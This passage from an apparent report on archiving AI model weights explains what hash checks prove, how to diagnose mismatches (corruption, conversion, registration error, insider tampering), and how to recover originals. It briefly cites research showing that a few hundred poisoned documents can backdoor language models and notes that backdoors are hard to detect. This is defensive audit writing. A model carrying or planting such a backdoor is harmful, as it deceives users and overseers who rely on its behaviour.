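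Another weakness of every remote method is that it shows only that the keeper has the original somewhere. An insider could keep the original weights on one disk to answer auditors and give researchers an altered copy from another. Whoever receives or runs a copy should therefore check that copy.

### What a match means

If a full hash of the file matches the original, the file contains the same bytes the keeper registered, as long as the hash function is sound. The match doesn't show that the model is safe or that its developer trained it honestly. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned training data can bias a model without leaving obvious traces. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a developer archives a model with such a backdoor, the file will still match its registered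 hash.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between AI and blockchain technology, argues that recording a model on a blockchain doesn't make it trustworthy. A record of the training data doesn't prove what the data contained. Even exact knowledge of the data doesn't determine how a model behaves, because the training procedure matters too. Training usually involves randomness, so nobody can verify the weights by repeating it. Even with the weights, there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor. The survey argues that a hash offers still less assurance, because identifying a model doesn't show that it deserves trust.

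This is correct, but an archive claims only that its weights are unchanged. According to the survey itself, developers can usefully publish hashes of open-weight models so that users know they have the authentic version. Users of an archived model need the same assurance. A safety test from 2026 applies to the archived copy only if the weights are the same, and a researcher comparing that model with a later one also needs the original weights. If a researcher with better tools finds a backdoor in 2035 and the weights match the original hash, the backdoor was already there in 2026, so nobody with later access to the vault can be blamed for it.

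### Where a mismatch comes from

A mismatch can have several causes. The auditor should start by using the manifest to find which files differ, and then look for other copies, logs and earlier results.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | a few flipped bits, or an unreadable stretch on one disk | disk error logs; another copy still matches |
| Conversion | almost every weights file differs, often in size too | undoing or repeating the documented conversion gives the expected bytes |
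| Registration error | all copies agree with each other but not with the anchor | the ceremony's logs show a missing file or a wrong setting; no full check has ever matched |
| Tampering | the altered file still loads and works | a copy from before the change matches; access logs show an unexplained write |

A single flipped bit is the easiest change to confirm. If the keeper saved a digest for every 4,096-byte block, which requires about 8 gigabytes of digests per terabyte of weights, an auditor can search the bad block for the flipped bit as Ayer searched the damaged log entry. Trying all 32,768 bits takes less than a second and also recovers the original block. With only one digest for a five-gigabyte file, the search is impractical because the auditor would have to try 40 billion bits and rehash much of the file each time. But a flipped bit is not always innocent, because changing the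 right bit in an important weight can cripple a model.

A format conversion that only rearranges the numbers can be harmless, since somebody can reverse it and recompute the original digest. But rounding the weights to save space discards information, so no later calculation on the rounded file can confirm what it came from.

An insider who tampered with the weights would probably prefer to blame the mismatch on an error in registering the original hash. Earlier successful checks are the best defense against that claim. If full checks matched every year through 2030 and the 2031 check fails, the hash was registered correctly and something changed within the last year. A check soon after archiving is therefore especially valuable. If nobody compares the digest until 2050, investigators have to consider every explanation and review 24 years of access records.

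Suppose the 2031 check fails for one of the archive's 200 weights files. Block digests show changes in 12 adjacent blocks, which hold about 25,000 weights. A second copy at a storage company still matches. Comparing the two copies, the auditor finds that each weight moved by a percent or two and that the file still loads. A failing disk would probably have produced wilder values, a conversion would have affected the other files, and the 2030 match rules out a mistake in the registration. Somebody most likely edited the weights. The digests can't show who did it, so investigators have to rely on access logs and interviews. If the keeper refuses the check or says it can't run one, outsiders should treat that as a failure, as Ateniese and colleagues do with a storage company that doesn't answer.

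### Getting the original back

The second copy in this example can also replace lost weights, which no anchor can do. A 32-byte digest holds too little information to rebuild a terabyte of weights, though it can help correct a few flipped bits. The proof-of-retention proposal avoids extra copies because each one is another target for thieves, so it can reveal a loss but not undo it.

An archive can limit the risk of theft by giving an encrypted copy to an outside organization and splitting the decryption key among several others. The archive doesn't need to trust whoever stored the copy, because any file that matches the anchored digest is the original. If every official copy were lost, the archive could even restore the weights from a copy stolen years earlier, if it matched the digest.
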